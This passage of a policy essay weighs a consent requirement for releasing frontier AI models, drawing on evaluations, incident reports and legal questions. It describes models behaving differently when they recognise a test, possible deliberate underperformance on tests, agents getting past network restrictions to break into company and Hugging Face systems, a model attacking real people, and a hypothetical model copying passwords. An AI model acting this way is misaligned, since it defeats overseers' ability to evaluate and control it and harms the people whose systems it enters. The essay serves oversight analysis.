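Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, for example those that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research. They counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so identifying the firms is the easiest condition to meet. The rules would still have to define what needs consent. The British nuclear regulator offers a workable example, since it licenses the operator and then specifies which steps need its consent. An AI body could likewise require covered companies to report every new model and every large change,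 then choose which ones to examine. This would give the body more discretion, which a hostile government could abuse.

### Measuring the danger

A drug reviewer knows to look for liver damage, has standard measurements for it, and can estimate its frequency from trials on many patients. For many AI risks, nobody can assign a probability, and Carpenter and Ezell worry more about harms nobody has yet imagined. They cite the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

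Dangerous cyber skills, at least, have become much easier to demonstrate since they wrote. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a test called Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a company with valuable research. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two OpenAI models completed the attack the first time AISI used the test, and one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in just over five hours without human help.

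The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result does not show that a customer could break into a real company as easily. AISI still regards the result as a minimum, because the models did original security research that AISI had not seen a model do before. A body could fairly refuse or restrict a model on this evidence. But once every new model completes a test, the test no longer helps the body tell them apart, and the body needs a harder one. If building that test takes another five months, the body has to start before it knows which model it will examine.

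### Models that recognise a test

Hacking skill is only part of the danger, so reviewers also use alignment evaluations to check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, or whether it will cheat, deceive or exceed its permissions when it has the chance. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their models will always behave as intended, according to AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), draws on AISI's testing of models before release and concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

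A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic tries to measure how often this happens. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not report how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

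Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gives a rough idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, did so in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The post reports the change in a single environment, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative.

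If the figures are about right, ten independent runs would catch at least one shortcut about 98% of the time at a rate of 34%, but only about 52% of the time at a rate of 7%. At 7%, the tester would need nearly sixty runs to reach 98%. A consent body could therefore use more runs to make up for a model that behaves somewhat better under test, but more runs would not help with a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test.

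Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on OpenAI's safety testing, describes a study in which the models most inclined to reason about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cybersecurity test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

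Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation. A consent law should adopt that rule, because developers will be tempted to excuse a failure by arguing that the model knew nobody could get hurt. Good behaviour from a model that suspected a test should count for less than a failure, because it is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it suspects nothing.

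Developers also have difficulty testing their models reliably. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, either on its own or because a person told it to. If the developer gave that instruction, a consenting body would have to treat it as fraud.

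The body could first assess what a model can do when testers push it as hard as they can. A model that cannot plan a serious attack is acceptably safe in that respect, however it is inclined to behave. As models improve, fewer will pass this test, and the body will have to rely on outside controls, records of real use and gradual release. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they combine several kinds of evidence for this reason. Weak tests also make the burden of proof more important, because a model that hides its faults will go on sale if the government has to prove it is dangerous.

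### Use inside the company

Carpenter and Ezell noted that a drug that fails in trials can be shelved without harming anyone. An unreleased AI model, however, may already be in use. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister, in a letter published on 30 November, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February.

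Some of the worst known incidents happened before release. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. A consent requirement that began at release would not have applied, because OpenAI was not releasing anything.

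An earlier hold point is harder to place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting a model work widely as an agent inside the company. But the most worrying behaviour appeared later, in monitored internal use, partly because testers cannot reproduce long tasks on a live network in a day. If the body forbade internal use until it was satisfied, it would lose the best evidence. It could instead consent first to use by a small, closely monitored group, then to wider use, and have the logs sent to its own staff.

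The body would also have to know the model exists. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the owners of large data centres could detect big training runs, but this would reveal less about a small model with unusual skills. They contrast AI developers with banks, which report hundreds of indicators every quarter to agencies that together employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

### After consent

Any safeguard the body approves will probably fail at some point. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers could get round the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A body that demanded safeguards no one could bypass would refuse every model. It could reasonably require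 that bypasses be hard to find, and that the developer report new ones quickly and be able to switch off the affected function.

Conditions on consent need enforcement. Of the 85 follow-up studies attached to new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 by 2013. A consent body for AI could do better by making its consent expire, so that a developer that ignored the conditions would lose the right to keep selling its model.

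Expiring consent and an off switch are useless once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards through further training, so the body would have to judge the model as though it had none. It could require the developer to run the model as an online service first and apply separately for consent to publish the weights.

Foreign models are a larger gap. A law can require consent from any company that sells a model in the country, but it cannot stop people from downloading weights published abroad. Castro concludes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the requirement would burden American firms while determined attackers got models elsewhere. The strength of this objection depends on how far the best downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones. If they are six months behind, a consent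 requirement could give network defenders up to six months to prepare. It would achieve much less if the two were level.

International rules could narrow the gap. Carpenter and Ezell offer some grounds for hope, since European drug regulation began looser than American regulation and, in many observers' view, became stricter, though this took decades. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement on AI and plans to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year.

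### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is delay. Castro notes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI companies often develop models in months. The comparison is rather unfair, because the FAA's review follows an aircraft through design and construction, and a legislature can set a deadline for AI reviews. But a deadline only limits the body's own review. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost in drug regulation comes from the experiments done before the decision. Good evidence about an AI model's long-term behaviour also takes time to collect, however quickly officials read it.

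Requiring approval also favours large firms. Small ones have fewer people to run tests and write reports, and the regulator may approve products sooner from a company it knows and trusts. A spending threshold would exempt most small developers, but it would also exempt any developer that made a dangerous model cheaply. Larger companies might still use their influence to shape the tests around their own products, a form of the regulatory capture that the Cato Institute expects from any vetting agency.

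The most serious objection in the United States is that the government could misuse a consent gate for political ends. Castro asks readers to imagine Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense if the government had been able to hold up all of the company's releases. Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, replies that the White House already has a standing veto in practice. Even Cato, which opposes vetting, thinks the present informal process may be worse. That is a good argument for replacing the informal process with a law, but a weaker one for giving the power to a federal board, since after *Slaughter* the president could probably fire its members.

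CAISI's budget may also be too small for a consent gate. If one specialist cost $300,000 a year, its $15 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. In the earlier staffing example, three simultaneous reviews in 45 days needed 57 people. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI. Castro also wants more money for it, but wants it to be a partner to the companies, without the power of approval.

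An accident can interrupt even a well-funded tester's work for weeks. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after reporting its July incident and resumed most testing only at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Under a consent law, developers would have had to wait because of the regulator's own accident or, if the regulator's silence counted as consent, could have released models that nobody had examined. The law would need a second qualified laboratory to take over testing.

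### The First Amendment

Castro compares AI models to publications, which the American government may not ordinarily vet in advance. Whether the Constitution protects models in the same way is an open question. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text that people use it to write, but not its weights.

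They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program whose author needed an export licence to publish it. A district court agreed with Bernstein that the software was speech. The appeals court declined to extend this to object code, which instructs a machine and which people do not read. Weights resemble object code in this respect, but the case is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court never heard it.

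If courts treat a release as speech, Mark and Scher expect them to uphold approval rules as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing scheme with procedural safeguards. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

The safeguards might change how a consent law works, though. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short fixed period, to go to court if it wanted to stop a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. If courts applied these rules strictly to AI, developers would no longer have to prove their models safe, and binding consent would lose much of what distinguishes it from a court order. A consent law would be easier to defend in court if judges accepted that model weights are mainly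 machinery rather than speech. It should also come from Congress, because Mark and Scher doubt that courts would let an agency claim this power under existing statutes.

### The case for a gate

Sexton mainly argues that someone should have to judge whether a model is safe to release. He points out that the FRONTIER Act would never require anyone to do so before the public gets the model. He wants release decisions to be as reversible as possible and tiered, so that people who defend critical infrastructure get access first.

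Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that still makes a difference. Outsiders can question, warn or publicly criticize most AI laboratories, but cannot stop them. The power to stop an irreversible step has to exist before the step is taken. Rosenbacke and colleagues nonetheless ask companies only to publish who can stop a release and whether anyone ever has, because a company can do this without waiting for its rivals. They would leave an outsider's veto to later contracts and laws.

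A consent gate has some support from within the industry. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites an essay from June in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that release should be blocked or reversed when a model does not meet safety standards. Wang accepts a gate for the most capable models but would leave the final decision on particular actions, such as a payment or a change to a hospital's systems, to the organisation that bears the consequences. A gate is compatible with that arrangement, since consent to release a model does not oblige anyone to let it act.

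Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from lighter rules first, as American drug law did over most of a century. They admit that this approach is weak where the worst AI risks are concerned, because those may be hard to recover from once they materialise. The case for introducing a gate before the tests are good is therefore stronger for people who expect such harm within a few years than for those who think it remote.

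### One release, step by step

In a hypothetical procedure with invented numbers, the law covers every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI. Each must report a new model before using it widely as an agent inside the company, and again before offering it to anyone outside. The body has five working days to say whether the step needs its consent, and the developer must wait for the answer. Nobody has to prove danger to start the process, so the delay that let France carry out two nuclear tests could not occur.

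The developer files the exact version of the model it wants to release, a copy without safeguards, and the results of every test it ran, including those it abandoned. It also files logs of internal use, a plan for monitoring customers, and a list of the changes it expects to make. The body has a week to request anything missing, then 45 days to decide. It can extend the deadline once, by 30 days, if it publishes its reasons. If it misses the deadline, consent counts as refused, and the developer can ask a judge to order a decision.

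Reviewers choose their own tests before reading the developer's conclusions. Without its safeguards, the model breaks into a simulated company network. Testers need nine hours to find a general way around the safeguards. In 400 runs of behaviour tests, the model exceeds its permissions twice, both times after noting that it is probably in a test. The body counts those two runs over the developer's objection, and gives the 398 clean runs limited weight because the model suspected a test in most of them too.

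On day 40 the body consents to a 90-day release to 50 organisations that defend important networks. The developer must fix the bypass, report any new one within 24 hours and keep the weights private. In the sixth week a customer notices that the model, after running for several days, has started copying passwords it does not need. None of the tests lasted that long. The developer retrains the model and files the new version. The body repeats its tests, adds a longer one, and on day 130 consents to a general release for six months. If it has not decided on renewal by then, the consent runs for one more month.

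Two months later a researcher publishes a way to make the model write working attacks. The body can immediately suspend the affected function for 14 days, and must then either lift the suspension or justify a longer one in writing. It does not need to take the whole service offline, as Anthropic had to do in June.

The developer can appeal against a refusal, a condition or a suspension to a court with technical advisers. The court has 21 days to rule, and the body's decision stands in the meantime. People who would bear the risk can appeal against a consent. An online release can go ahead during their appeal, but publication of weights has to wait.

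### A company's decision or a minister's

In this procedure the company decides whether to release a model, but it needs the body's consent. A legislature could instead let a minister clear each model and also require the body's agreement. The table shows what happens if the company wants to release, nobody issues an emergency order, and the company does not follow unwelcome advice.

| Minister | Body | Company decides, body must consent | Minister clears, body must agree | Body only advises the company |
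|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | Released | Released | Released |
| In favour | Against | Blocked | Blocked | Released |
| Against | In favour | Released | Blocked | Released |
| Against | Against | Blocked | Blocked | Released |

The two consent arrangements give different results only when the minister objects and the body does not. The minister may object because of secret intelligence about the danger, or because of a grudge against the company. Letting ministers submit their evidence to the body would allow it to consider the intelligence without letting a minister block a release over a grudge.

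Involving a minister makes more sense where ministers already decide alone, as the American administration in effect did with GPT-5.6. Requiring the independent body's consent as well would stop a minister from approving a dangerous model to please the industry.

### The same release under advice only

Suppose instead that the company must file the same evidence and wait for the body's opinion, but need not follow it. On day 40 the body advises releasing the model to 50 organisations. If the company agrees, the outcome is the same as before. But a competitor has just launched a similar model, and the company thinks its own tests are good enough, so it fixes the bypass and releases the model to everyone that day.

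The password fault now appears among millions of customers. Because the model is an online service, the company can still correct the fault, perhaps within a week or two of the first complaint. The harm done by then depends on luck and on how closely the company monitors the model. The body can publish its opinion and embarrass the company, and the government can issue an emergency order if it can show enough danger.

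Requiring consent has a real drawback here as well. If the password fault had never existed and nobody had found a use for the model in attacks, the veto would have kept a good product from most customers for 90 days, about a quarter of its competitive life if that lasts a year. Some of them might have used it to repair their own systems. If the model's faults stay hidden both in the tests and from the first 50 customers, both procedures end with a dangerous model on general release.

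The two procedures differ most if the company wants to publish the weights. Under the consent procedure, publication needs a separate agreement, and a body that has seen the model break into a network with its safeguards removed would almost certainly refuse. If the body could only advise, the company could publish on day 40. When the password fault came to light in the sixth week, the company could correct its own copy but not other people's copies.
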